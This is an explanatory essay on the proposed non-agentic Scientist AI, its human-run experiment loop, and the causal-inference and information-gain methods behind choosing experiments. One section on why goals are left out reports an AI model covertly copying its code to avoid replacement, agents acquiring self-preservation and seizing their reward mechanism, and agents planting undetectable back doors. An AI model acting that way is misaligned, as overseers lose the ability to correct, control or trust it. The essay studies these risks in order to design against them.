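# Human-run experiments for a non-agentic scientist AI

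## What is a non-agentic scientist AI, and how did experiments enter the plan?

A Scientist AI is a proposed artificial intelligence system that generates theories to explain data and gives probabilities for answers to questions, but has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, proposed it with colleagues at Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, and LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he launched in 2025 to develop the system. They offer it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. People would act on a Scientist AI's explanations and predictions; the system itself would not act.

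Science needs experiments as well as explanations, because two theories can fit all the existing data and still disagree about what would happen if somebody changed a dose or a temperature. Bengio's group proposes that the AI suggest informative experiments and that people carry them out. The group added this human-run loop almost two years after the original plan, and its more recent papers leave the loop's role uncertain.

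### A world model and a Predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. The world model generates causal theories, in ordinary or formal language, that would explain the observations so far. The Predictor, which the paper calls the "inference machine", takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

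That number comes from many theories at once. The system gives each theory a probability after taking the data into account, and the whole set of these probabilities is the posterior over theories. A theory earns a larger share by being short and by fitting the data:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. The second is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observations if the theory is true.

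Suppose that theories A and B explain everything known about a drug equally well, but B takes three more bits to state. A is then 2³ = 8 times as probable as B, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the chance of a dangerous side effect is 10% under A and 90% under B, the Predictor weights these figures by the theories' probabilities and returns about 19%. An ordinary training method could settle on A alone and return 10%. Suppose a new measurement then gives a result that had a probability of 10% under A and 80% under B. The two theories become equally probable, and the Predictor's estimate rises to 50%. The source of new data matters so much to this design because one well-chosen measurement can change the posterior substantially.

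Nobody can list every possible theory, so the plan is to train neural networks that approximate both the posterior and the averaged answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried such methods only on narrow domains, with theories short enough for a small network to generate, and that nobody had yet shown how the methods would scale.

Much of the data would be human writing, but people write to persuade and sometimes write falsehoods. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), proposes recording claims without treating them as true. For example, the training data would record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, and leave the system to infer whether his claim is true. The network should then learn about people's aims as facts to explain, without adopting them.

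### Why leave out the goals?

Developers train today's leading models to imitate human text and then reward them for answers that score well. Bengio and colleagues argue that either step can give a system goals that nobody specified. Self-preservation helps with almost any goal, so a capable agent is likely to acquire it whatever its original task. Written instructions have loopholes, and a system that optimises more strongly finds more of them. In the extreme case, an agent that maximises reward gets the most by taking control of the mechanism that delivers it and then keeping people away from that mechanism. Bengio and colleagues don't give their own estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is. They argue for precaution because the possible harm is extreme and nobody knows its probability.

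Some of this behaviour has already appeared in tests. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio cites an experiment in which a model learned that a new version would replace it and covertly copied its code to where the new version was going to run. Untrusted agents also pose a risk specific to research. If scientists use one to help design safer AI, it could give them code with back doors that they cannot detect.

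The 2025 paper describes agency as a matter of degree, with three components: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions a system can take to change the world. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but have none. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has this capacity because it favours winning. A classifier trained only to match observed frequencies does not, but it would acquire a preference if its designers gave one class double weight. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.

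The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but restricts affordances and goal-directedness. It can only output a probability, and the training objective has a single correct value for any consistent question, so the AI cannot choose among answers based on their effects. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next. Its designers reason that removing just one of these three (intelligence, affordances or goal-directedness) would prevent most of the danger, and they restrict two for redundancy.

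The case for safety depends more on limiting the system's goals than on limiting its affordances. People act on the system's answers, and Bengio and colleagues grant that even a system that only answers questions may count as an agent acting indirectly through its users. A proposed experiment that a laboratory performs affects the world more than a reported probability does. That case therefore relies on the claim that training never rewards the system for the effects of its outputs, a condition that the later papers call consequence invariance.

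### Experiments in the plan, 2023 to 2026

In the first version of the plan, the AI would neither run experiments nor suggest them. In his May 2023 blog post *AI Scientists*, Bengio modelled the system on a human physicist "who never does any experiment". It would read the scientific literature, including reports of experiments that people had run, and work out theories consistent with all of it. Bengio suggested that this approach could support a ban on powerful autonomous systems that act in the world, including "experimentalists", unless somebody had proved them safe.

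The same post used terms that have since disappeared. Bengio called the network that generates theories the AI Scientist. He called the network that answers questions the AI Agent, because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then follow the answer. He considered the AI Scientist the safer of the two. The "AI Agent" of 2023 does nearly the same job as the Predictor, which the later papers present as the non-agentic core of the design. They base that description on how the Predictor is built and trained, but they still warn that a user could turn it into an agent by acting on its answers and feeding back the results.

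By February 2024, Bengio had noted in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that several causal models can fit even an infinite amount of observational data if the data do not cover all possible interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, as an experimenter does, whereas an observer takes whatever value occurs. Bengio proposed that the system keep every plausible theory in play and reject an action if any of them predicts major harm. He borrowed the idea of exploration from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, but placed it in "the space of hypotheses, not the space of real-world actions". Searching among hypotheses guards against overlooking a theory but cannot settle which of the remaining theories is true. A safety check can work without that answer because it needs only to err on the side of caution, but a programme of scientific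 discovery will eventually require it. The post contains no plan for getting it by experiment.

The plan came a year later, in the February 2025 paper, where Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The system starts from data, maintains its posterior over theories, and uses that posterior to sample experiments likely to reduce the uncertainty. Humans "perform or simulate" the experiments, the results join the data, and the cycle begins again. A separate network, the experiment generator, would propose the experiments. A guardrail would screen out dangerous or unethical ones by blocking any whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The passage does not specify who chooses among the proposals. It is meant to show that scientific discovery does not require agents trained by reinforcement learning.

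The paper also gives a reason why the cycle may be less burdensome than it looks. Describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, while strong play requires a large neural network, which can be trained on games generated from the rules. Similarly, the paper suggests that a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle determine the laws of physics, and simulations based on those laws could supply the rest of the training data. If this holds beyond physics, human experimenters would need to supply only the information that identifies the right theory. Physics is a favourable case, however, because its laws are unusually compact.

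The cycle seems to conflict with the same paper's safety argument, in which the system trains on a static dataset and has no feedback loop with the outside world. Proposing experiments and taking in the results looks like some kind of feedback. The two passages are compatible if the data stay fixed during each round of training and grow only between rounds.

LawZero's overview of March 2026 seems to step back from the cycle. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the system "neither performs experiments itself" nor has any drive to understand more than it can deduce from past data. If two theories are equally consistent with all past observations, the Scientist AI averages across both. It does not seek an experiment to tell them apart, and users cannot give it a drive to do so. The overview does not forbid the 2025 arrangement outright. The Predictor could still return its average while the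 experiment generator, a different network, works out which measurement would distinguish the theories. But the drive to resolve uncertainty would then lie with the generator or the people who use it, and the overview's assurance covers neither.

The formal safety case followed in the summer of 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous in its own right. Their argument assumes a fixed dataset, so the consequences of the Predictor's answers may not feed back into the same training run. If people observe those consequences, they may add the observations only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later run. The human-run loop could satisfy this rule by holding each batch of results until the next round of training.

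Two conditions in that paper bear on experiments. First, the data must be informative, meaning that a growing dataset eventually captures everything observable facts could reveal about the true causal model. This condition does not specify who should gather the data or how. Second, the paper assumes that nobody has selected the data to steer the Predictor's later effects, and it leaves such attacks outside its analysis. Both conditions become more demanding once an AI helps choose what people measure. In one remark, the paper does call for something like deliberate experiment on a small scale. Designers could stage toy situations in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts, and add the results to the data.

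### LawZero in late 2026

Bengio is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, whose Scientist AI is still a research programme. The 2026 safety paper sets out what converting raw text into attributed claims must achieve, but it gives no finished algorithm and leaves several of its assumptions about meaning and training to future tests. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with trials of each component at increasing scales.

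LawZero says little about experiment design in its public plans. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its press release for the safety paper, names two uses for the Predictor, as a guardrail for other AI systems and as a research tool that generates hypotheses and reasons about probabilities. It does not mention proposing experiments. It reports that LawZero is now working on agentic extensions, which are larger systems that act and contain the Predictor, and makes clear that the safety case does not by itself cover them.

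A 2025 paper describes the human-run loop in a few paragraphs. Nobody has withdrawn the proposal, but LawZero has not developed it much in its main publications since. Its most obvious drawback is speed, since people must set up and perform each experiment before the system can learn from it, while an automated laboratory can run through the night. The delay also affects whether the arrangement would last. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous AI, and a laboratory that drops the human step may gain time on one that keeps it. The design may also have moved agency into the people and the surrounding code without showing that science can do without it, because if the system can find out which theory is true only when somebody intervenes in the world on its suggestion, the loop as a whole still acts.

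## What can an experiment teach that recorded data cannot?

A Scientist AI would need new experiments only if existing records left open something it had to know. Passive observation leaves open the question of what would happen if somebody changed something. But a scientific library also describes experiments that people have already run, so how much the system needs new ones depends on what the library covers.

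### Seeing and doing

*Axiomatization of Interventional Probability Distributions* (2023) gives the example of smoking and stained teeth, which often occur together. Whitening people's teeth would not affect their smoking, but forcing them to smoke would stain their teeth. Someone who knew only how often the two occur together could not tell which causes the other.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(y | x) is the probability of y in cases where X happens to have the value x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if somebody sets X to x. People with white teeth are less likely than average to smoke, so P(smoker | white teeth) is low. Whitening everybody's teeth would not change who smokes, so P(smoker | do(white teeth)) is the smoking rate in the whole population.

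The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to explain what setting a variable involves. The gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. A cook who sees a low flame can infer that the gas is low, but a cook who produced that flame with kerosene and a match can infer nothing about the gas. The intervention replaces the rule that normally determines the flame and leaves every other rule in place, so it affects the meat but not the gas. Randomised drug trials use the same principle. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who gets it.

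### Theories that observation cannot separate

Suppose that two components of a machine, X and Y, are each on half the time and agree 90% of the time. Out of 100 records, about 45 show both on, 45 both off, and 10 a mismatch. One theory is that X comes on at random and Y copies it with 90% reliability. A second theory reverses the roles. In a third, a hidden component Z is on half the time, and X and Y each copy it independently with about 94.7% reliability. All three theories produce the same frequencies, but they predict different results if an engineer sets X or Y by hand.

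| Theory | Chance that Y is on, having seen X on | Chance that Y is on after switching X on | Chance that X is on after switching Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hidden Z causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every record of the machine running by itself has the same probability under each theory, so even a billion such records would leave the posterior over these theories equal to the prior. If only the first two theories are possible and they start out equally probable, the Predictor will give a 70% chance that switching X on turns Y on, however many of these records it has. This reasonably reflects its uncertainty, but the true figure is either 90% or 50%. If an engineer switched X on ten times and Y came on in nine of them, the first theory would become about 40 times as probable as the second. Distinguishing the second theory from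 the third would require switching Y.

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same pattern of dependence and independence among the variables. With three variables, A might cause B and B cause C, or the chain might run the other way, or B might cause both A and C. In all three graphs, A and C vary together but are independent among observations with the same value of B, so a researcher can't tell the graphs apart from that pattern alone.

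Observation can identify some graphs because no other graph produces the same pattern in the data. If A and C are independent causes of B, they become related once B is known. On the grill, the gas level and the igniter may be unrelated, but if the gas is on and there is no flame, nobody has pressed the igniter. In *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2006), Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines sort the 25 possible graphs on three variables into 11 equivalence classes, each made up of graphs that observation cannot tell apart. Four classes contain a single graph, which observation can therefore identify. The largest class contains the six graphs in which every variable is directly linked to every other, and observation cannot determine the direction of any of their arrows.

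*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three layers of question, about seeing, doing and imagining. Whether aspirin will cure a headache is a question about doing. Whether aspirin cured yesterday's headache is a question about imagining, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the aspirin. The paper proves the much more general result that, for almost all causal models, data from one layer do not determine the answers at the layers above. More data from the same layer does not help, and neither does more computing power. Experiments therefore also leave many questions about imagined alternatives open. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) builds on this result to study models that imply the same observational data but predict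 different effects of interventions.

### How many experiments would be enough?

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines also calculated how many experiments it takes to identify a whole causal graph in the worst case. By their definition, an experiment randomises one or more variables and measures all the variables often enough to establish which ones vary together, so a single experiment may involve thousands of measurements.

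Randomising X removes every normal influence on it, so any variable that still varies with X must be an effect of X. If Y does not vary with X, then either Y causes X or neither causes the other. This experiment cannot show which, because randomising X removes any effect of Y on X. It does show which of the remaining variables are directly linked. If an experimenter randomises all but one of the variables, one at a time, every pair will include a randomised variable, so the experiments will show the direction of any link. An experiment on a third variable will have shown whether the pair is directly linked. N − 1 experiments are therefore enough to find the causal links among N variables when N is more than two.

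The more traditional approach, varying one factor while holding all the others constant, can require far more experiments. For ten genes with three levels of activity each, Eberhardt and colleagues put its worst case at 295,245 experiments or more, compared with nine for their own procedure.

Randomising many variables at once reduces the number of experiments again, to log₂(N) rounded down, plus one, in the worst case, as Eberhardt and colleagues showed in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (2005). For 20 variables, that is 5 experiments, which can be planned by giving each variable a different five-digit binary number. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves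 the other alone, which tests for an arrow in that direction. Each pair also needs a second test, either in the opposite direction or with both variables left alone, and it gets one as long as no variable has a 1 in all five places. A laboratory that could randomise only two variables at a time would need 14 experiments.

These numbers rest on the generous assumptions that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that the way cases enter the sample does not distort the pattern. Every independence in the data must also reflect a missing causal connection rather than two influences that cancel out, and the experimenter must have perfect data and be able to intervene on every variable. Eberhardt and colleagues acknowledge that scientists usually do not know whether they have measured all the common causes. They conjecture that with hidden causes,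 N single-variable experiments or 2 log₂(N) larger ones would always suffice. For 20 variables, that is 20 single-variable experiments or about nine larger ones.

These are worst cases, however. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments needed, and a lucky first experiment can identify a three-variable graph by itself. When experimenters randomise one variable at a time, choosing each experiment for its expected information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty it would bring) cannot guarantee fewer than N − 1 experiments. Eberhardt and colleagues did not calculate how many experiments this would save on average.

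The figures suggest that people could supply the missing causal information in a manageable number of experiments, at least where they can intervene freely. Biologists, for example, can suppress several genes at once, but a researcher studying diet, income and schooling could hardly randomise ten such variables across a population.

### What observation can settle with the help of assumptions

Scientists can choose between causal theories without intervening, but only by relying on assumptions. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines its field as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and notes that it needs assumptions beyond those required to describe associations.

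The most familiar assumption is that causes come before their effects. In their 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues build it into the Scientist AI by excluding any causal model in which a cause is dated later than its effect. If X always changed a second before Y in the machine's log, the AI could rule out the theory that Y causes X. It still couldn't rule out a hidden cause, Z, that changes both, because Z might affect X first.

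An accident can serve as an intervention, because an intervention only has to set a variable independently of the rest of the system. If lightning jammed X in the on position, Y's behaviour afterwards would be as informative as if an engineer had thrown the switch. Researchers call such events natural experiments. Showing that the event was independent is hard, since the same lightning may have damaged Y's wiring. A randomised trial avoids this problem by using a coin flip to set the variable.

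Assumptions about noise can also reveal which of two quantities causes the other. Suppose that A is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that B equals A plus a random error between −1 and 1. The error has the same range for every value of A, but the spread of possible values of A depends on B. If B is 5, A could be anywhere from 4 to 6, but if B is 10.8, A must lie between 9.8 and 10. Someone who assumes that the error is independent of the cause can therefore conclude that A causes B. This method fails in some common cases, such as a straight-line relationship in which both the cause and the error follow bell curves. It also fails for the machine. Exchanging the names X and Y leaves all the frequencies unchanged, so no rule about noise that treats the two components alike could favour one direction.

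A prior that favours simple theories, such as the Scientist AI's, gives the shorter of two theories a higher probability when both fit the observations equally well. If the longer theory were true, the system would favour the wrong one, and more observations of the same kind could never correct the error.

Researchers who already know roughly how their variables influence one another can learn much more from recorded data. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for converting some questions about the effects of actions into calculations on observed frequencies. For example, if age were the only factor that influenced both exercise and heart disease, comparing people of the same age would reveal the effect of exercise. Such methods are most valuable where an experiment would be unethical. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of stress during pregnancy, which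 researchers may not induce to study its effect on the fetus. However, the methods assume a known causal graph (a map of which variables influence which), and the evidence for that graph may come from earlier experiments.

### Experiments that people have already run

Bareinboim and colleagues proved a limit on what anyone can learn about interventions from observation alone, but much of the scientific record describes interventions. Suppose an engineer reports that she switched X on ten times and that Y came on nine times. Those trials bear on a system's theories in the same way whether the system only reads the report or proposed the trials itself. Bengio relied on this in his 2023 proposal for an AI that only reads.

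The record has to show that somebody set X, or the ten trials will look like ordinary operation. The system also has to assess whether the report is true. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, replicated experimental measurements can count as direct observations, unlike most published claims. Training would also include questions phrased with do(), so that the Predictor learns to distinguish setting a variable from seeing its value.

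*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Bengio's plan cannot work because nobody can deduce the correct causal model without making causal assumptions or taking actions. According to the post, Bengio wants a system that understands causes but bases it on conditional probabilities, which capture only associations, however much data the system has.

One commenter accepted the central claim but thought the post underestimated how easy it is to find usable assumptions. The commenter argued that causes generally precede their effects and people usually use causal language correctly, so an AI could learn a lot about causes from how people write about them. A reply objected that this would make the system an index of causal knowledge people had already written down, not a scientist, and that time order would not help much.

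Causal conclusions need assumptions or actions, as the post says, but other people can take the actions. The Scientist AI's data would include reports of interventions, and its theories are causal models, each of which gives a definite probability for what follows an intervention. A probability that takes the engineer's ten trials into account captures more than an association. Those trials would be just as informative whatever had led someone to run them, which counts against the post's suggestion that learning new causal models takes reinforcement learning.

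A reader can work out more by combining results than the complaint about indexing allows. In one example from Eberhardt and colleagues, an experiment on the first of three variables doesn't show whether the second causes the first. An experiment on the second variable answers that question but leaves open the direction of the link between the first and third. Together, the two experiments identify the whole causal graph. If two laboratories had published them separately, a system that read both papers could draw a causal conclusion that neither paper contained.

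The complaint is stronger at the edge of current knowledge. People write accurately about the effects of smoking because researchers have studied them for decades. But they can only guess at the effects of a compound that nobody has made, and an AI that trusted their causal language would adopt those guesses.

Even on familiar subjects, recorded data may not cover the conditions that matter. Two theories of a drug might predict the same effects at every dose up to 50 milligrams but very different effects at 200. Bengio and colleagues require every future event to follow a causal mechanism that also operated in the past, so evidence about old cases can bear on new ones. But this requirement does not guarantee that anyone has tested the mechanism at 200 milligrams.

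Unpublished failures cause a different problem. Suppose 20 laboratories test a useless treatment, one gets a positive result by chance, and only that one publishes. The 2026 design calls for modeling how observations are selected for the dataset, so the system might learn that journals prefer positive results and give those results less weight. It still could not recover what the other 19 laboratories measured.

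Bengio and colleagues write in the safety paper that their theorems do not settle whether a finite dataset contains enough information to assess the relevant hazards. They require that the data eventually capture everything observable facts could reveal, but a fact counts as directly observable only if it has some chance of entering the data. If nobody was ever going to switch X or Y, the data could meet this requirement without showing which one causes the other.

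More experiments would help, but they would never eliminate every rival theory. Bengio wrote in 2023 that eliminating them all would take the results of infinitely many experiments on all possible causal variables, which is impossible because, for example, "we cannot move the sun around ourselves". The figures of 5 and 19 experiments are compatible with this because they assume a complete list of 20 variables that people can manipulate. In the real world, there may always be another variable that nobody has thought of.

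Only some of the differences between the surviving theories matter. The formalism of Bengio and colleagues cannot distinguish a model in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds from one in which the mass in pounds causes the mass in kilograms, and no experiment could change one without the other. The difference between the two theories of the drug does matter, because a doctor considering the higher dose needs to know which is true. Until somebody finds evidence that distinguishes them, the Predictor can only average their answers.

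## How would the system choose experiments for people to run?

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues take most of their method for choosing experiments from earlier work on discovering drugs and materials. Statisticians have used the method's central measure, expected information gain, since the 1950s. Training a network to propose experiments by that measure is much newer, and researchers have tested only parts of the plan.

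### One turn of the cycle

Suppose again that two theories of a drug predict the same results for every dose up to 50 milligrams but different results at 200, and that the posterior gives each theory a probability of 50%. The experiment generator would propose a 200-milligram trial far more often than a 20-milligram one, because the result at the lower dose would not help distinguish the theories.

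The guardrail then checks each candidate for harm. A rule such as "do not endanger patients" has several reasonable interpretations, so the system estimates the probability that an experiment would violate at least one of them. If one theory of the drug predicts liver damage in 80% of patients at 200 milligrams and the other, equally probable theory predicts none, the estimated risk to each patient is 40%, and the guardrail would block the trial. That trial would be the most informative one, because the theories disagree about the harm itself. Researchers would instead need a less direct test, such as dosing liver cells in a dish. Bengio and colleagues also propose ruling out experiments in which the AI would tamper with its own sources of information.

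People choose which of the remaining candidates to run, and developers retrain the system on the dataset with the results added. In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues require developers to choose between versions of the Predictor by how well they fit the fixed dataset, never by how their predictions turn out after release. So a laboratory could not choose a version based on how many successful experiments it had led to.

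### How much would an experiment teach?

The entropy of the theories, H(T), measures how uncertain the system is about which one is true:

H(T) = −Σ P(t) log₂ P(t)

The sum runs over all the theories. Two equally probable theories have an entropy of 1 bit, but if one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the result r:

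Gain(e) = H(T) − Σ P(r | e) H(T | r, e)

*JADAI* (2025), a paper on adapting experiments as results come in, distinguishes this expected gain from the realised gain, which researchers can calculate only after seeing the result. The realised gain can be negative. Suppose a system is 90% sure that X causes Y in the two-component machine, but an engineer switches X on and Y does not respond. The system's confidence should fall to 64%, which raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.94 bits. The expected gain is never negative, because such surprises are rare enough for the other results to outweigh them.

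The expected gain is the same quantity as the mutual information between theory and result, which measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Both entropies in the formula are averages of a logarithm over the possible pairs of theory and result, so subtracting one from the other gives:

Gain(e) = Σ P(t, r | e) log₂ [P(t | r, e) / P(t)]

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets equals P(r | t, e) / P(r | e), so the gain also equals the entropy of the result minus its average entropy once the theory is known. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, prefer this second form for calculation because a theory is usually much more complicated than a result. The second form also shows that a good experiment is one where the theories make confident but different predictions. A coin toss also has an uncertain result, but every theory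 gives it the same odds, so the gain is zero.

Suppose the machine has two equally likely theories, the first that X causes Y and the second that Y causes X. Watching the machine run gains 0 bits, because both theories predict the same frequencies. If an engineer switches X on, Y comes on 90% of the time under the first theory and 50% under the second, or 70% overall. If Y comes on, the first theory's probability rises to 64% and the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.940 bits. If Y stays off, that probability drops to 17% and the entropy to 0.650 bits. The average entropy afterwards is 0.7 × 0.940 + 0.3 × 0.650 = 0.853 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.147 bits.

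A less reliable instrument sharply reduces the gain. If the meter on Y is wrong 30% of the time, it will read "on" in 66% of trials under the first theory and, as before, in 50% under the second. The gain falls to about 0.019 bits, less than a seventh of its previous value.

One trial is rarely enough to decide between the theories, even with a perfect meter. If the engineer stops as soon as either theory is 99 times as probable as the other, the experiment will take about 13 repetitions on average if X causes Y, and about 10 if Y causes X. The second number is lower because a single failure of Y to respond counts heavily against the first theory. With the unreliable meter, the average is close to 90 whichever theory is true.

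### Why would the generator sample experiments at random?

There are too many possible experiments to calculate the expected information gain of each one. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate of 10⁶⁰ feasible small molecules, each of which a chemist might test. The 2025 paper therefore proposes using a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to generate experiments. A GFlowNet is a neural network that builds an object one piece at a time and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a score, called its reward. Here the objects are descriptions of experiments and the reward is the expected information gain.

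The name comes from an analogy with water flowing through branching pipes, where the amount that reaches each finished object equals its reward. For the machine, the network might first choose which component to switch and then which meter to use. Switching X is worth 0.147 bits with the accurate meter and 0.019 with the unreliable one, so 0.166 units should flow towards switching X and, by symmetry, the same amount towards switching Y. The network should therefore choose X half the time and, when it does, choose the accurate meter about 88.5% of the time.

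Many routes can lead to the same object, since a chemist could assemble the same fragments in a different order. The network handles this with a second set of probabilities, which run backwards from the finished object and divide its reward among the routes. One common training method adjusts the network until this equation holds for every route:

total flow × probability of the choices along the route = reward × probability of tracing that route backwards

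The total flow is the sum of all the rewards. The network learns this sum along with the probabilities, without having to list every object.

The same technique can sample theories. Jain and colleagues describe a GFlowNet that builds causal graphs one arrow at a time, with a reward equal to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. It closely matched the true posterior on problems small enough to solve exactly. The experiments covered only models whose likelihoods are easy to compute.

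A network that always chose the highest reward would never run a trial with the unreliable meter. Sampling makes more sense when the reward leaves something out. *Catalyst GFlowNet for electrocatalyst design* (2025) gives the example of a score that measures how strongly a catalyst binds a chemical but not whether the catalyst is stable. If the search returns many different high-scoring materials, laboratory tests may show that some are stable, whereas close relatives of one material might all fall apart. Variety also helps people who run several experiments at once, because running the same decisive experiment twice adds nothing.

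But under strict proportionality, the network may rarely choose a good experiment if there are many poor ones. If one design is worth 0.147 bits and 1,000 others are worth 0.001 bits each, the network will choose the good design only about 13% of the time. Squaring the rewards would raise that to about 96%. The 2025 paper allows this adjustment, since it requires only that the probability of choosing an experiment increase with its information gain.

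### Learning to estimate the gain

Training a GFlowNet takes many evaluations of the reward, and computing it exactly would mean averaging over all the theories and results each time. Bengio and colleagues propose training another network, the information-gain estimator, to predict that average from a description of the experiment. Its training data would be synthetic and require no laboratory work. An exploratory version of the generator proposes an experiment, and the system samples a relevant theory from its posterior, then a result that this theory predicts. The Predictor supplies both probabilities in the ratio P(r | t, e) / P(r | e), and the logarithm of that ratio is the training target.

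For the experiment of switching X on, the training data would contain four kinds of example:

| Theory sampled | Result sampled | Share of examples | Training target, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y comes on | 45% | 0.363 |
| X causes Y | Y stays off | 5% | −1.585 |
| Y causes X | Y comes on | 25% | −0.485 |
| Y causes X | Y stays off | 25% | 0.737 |

The weighted average of these targets is 0.147, which is the expected gain, although no single target equals it. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average of its targets, so it would converge on that value.

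The individual targets are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 bits, four times the gain itself. Estimating the gain of this one experiment with a standard error of 10% would take roughly 1,700 examples of it. Jain and colleagues expect the network to need as few as one example per experiment because it can learn from similar experiments, but that depends on how well it generalises. Its estimates will be least reliable for new experiments that resemble nothing in the training data, which may be just the ones a scientist wants.

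### From molecules to experiments

GFlowNets began with a related task, finding useful molecules. Jain and colleagues describe an early test in which researchers started with 2,000 molecules and trained a model to predict how well a molecule would bind to a protein. A GFlowNet used these predictions as its reward and generated a new batch. Docking software, which simulates binding, scored the batch, and the researchers added the scores to the data for the next round. The new molecules scored substantially better than the originals.

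Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, added the model's uncertainty to the reward so that the network would also propose sequences the model could learn from. *Improving Generative Flow Networks with Path Regularization* (2022) compares the results with those of DynaPPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on one of the tasks, designing peptides that kill microbes. The top 100 peptides from each method had almost the same average score (0.932 for the GFlowNet and 0.938 for DynaPPO), but the GFlowNet's were nearly twice as diverse and differed about three times as much from the known sequences. The goal was still to find good molecules, and reducing uncertainty was a means to it.

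Zhang, Pandey and Cherkasov (2025) ran the closest recent test of the Scientist AI's generator in *Why Pool When You Can Flow?*. They trained a classifier to predict which molecules would bind well to JAK2, a human protein and drug target. In each round, a GFlowNet generated molecules using a reward based on the mutual information between a molecule's label and the classifier's parameters. For comparison, an exhaustive method calculated that information for every molecule in a large library and chose those with the highest values. The classifier's F1 score peaked at 0.32 with the exhaustive method and 0.30 with the GFlowNet, on a scale where 1 means finding every good molecule without false alarms. To reach those peaks, the exhaustive method needed 12.2 million evaluations of the classifier and the GFlowNet needed 1.74 million.

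Running time fell by less, 12.5% for a library of 12 million molecules. Zhang and colleagues extrapolate that their method would be 2.5 times as fast with 50 million molecules. The result supports the idea that a network can learn to propose informative tests without scoring them all. However, reducing uncertainty about the parameters of one classifier is very different from choosing between scientific theories, and the classifier's accuracy remained low under both methods.

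Huidobro-Meezs, Paiva-Ortega and Vargas-Hernández (2026), in *Bottom-Up Design of Quantum Optical Experiments Using Discrete Generative Models*, used a GFlowNet to design whole experimental set-ups. Their system, Grinch, connects light paths and photon sources piece by piece to produce a chosen quantum state. It found several designs that, according to simulation, should produce the exact state, usually within the first quarter of its 5,000 samples. Its reward was the square of the simulated match to the target state, so this was an engineering problem with a known goal. A generator rewarded for finding informative experiments has a harder task, because its reward depends on a posterior that changes with every round of results.

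GFlowNets also do not always produce varied samples. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in practice they often get stuck in the regions they find first, although *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) states that a sufficiently trained GFlowNet will sample from every region of high reward. A laboratory could therefore receive a batch of near-duplicates.

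### What if the true theory is missing?

An estimate of expected information gain is only as reliable as the theories used to compute it. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) calls a set of models misspecified if no setting of their parameters can reproduce the process that generates the data. The Scientist AI would face this problem whenever its networks failed to generate a theory close enough to the truth.

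Suppose a hidden component Z controls both X and Y, but the system considers only the theories that X causes Y and that Y causes X. If the engineer can reach only X's switch, Y will come on in half the trials, as the second theory predicts. After about ten trials, on average, the system will wrongly be 99% sure that Y causes X. It will then estimate that switching Y would gain only 0.007 bits, about a twentieth of the original 0.147. Switching Y would expose the mistake, but a generator with many other questions to choose from would rarely propose it. If the engineer ran both experiments, each would be evidence against a different theory, and a person looking at the results might well suspect a common cause.

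Training the estimator cannot reveal the error, because all the synthetic results used in training come from theories the system already has. The Scientist AI has an advantage over methods that choose from a fixed list, since it is meant to generate new theories and might come up with Z. How often it would do so in an unfamiliar field is unknown.

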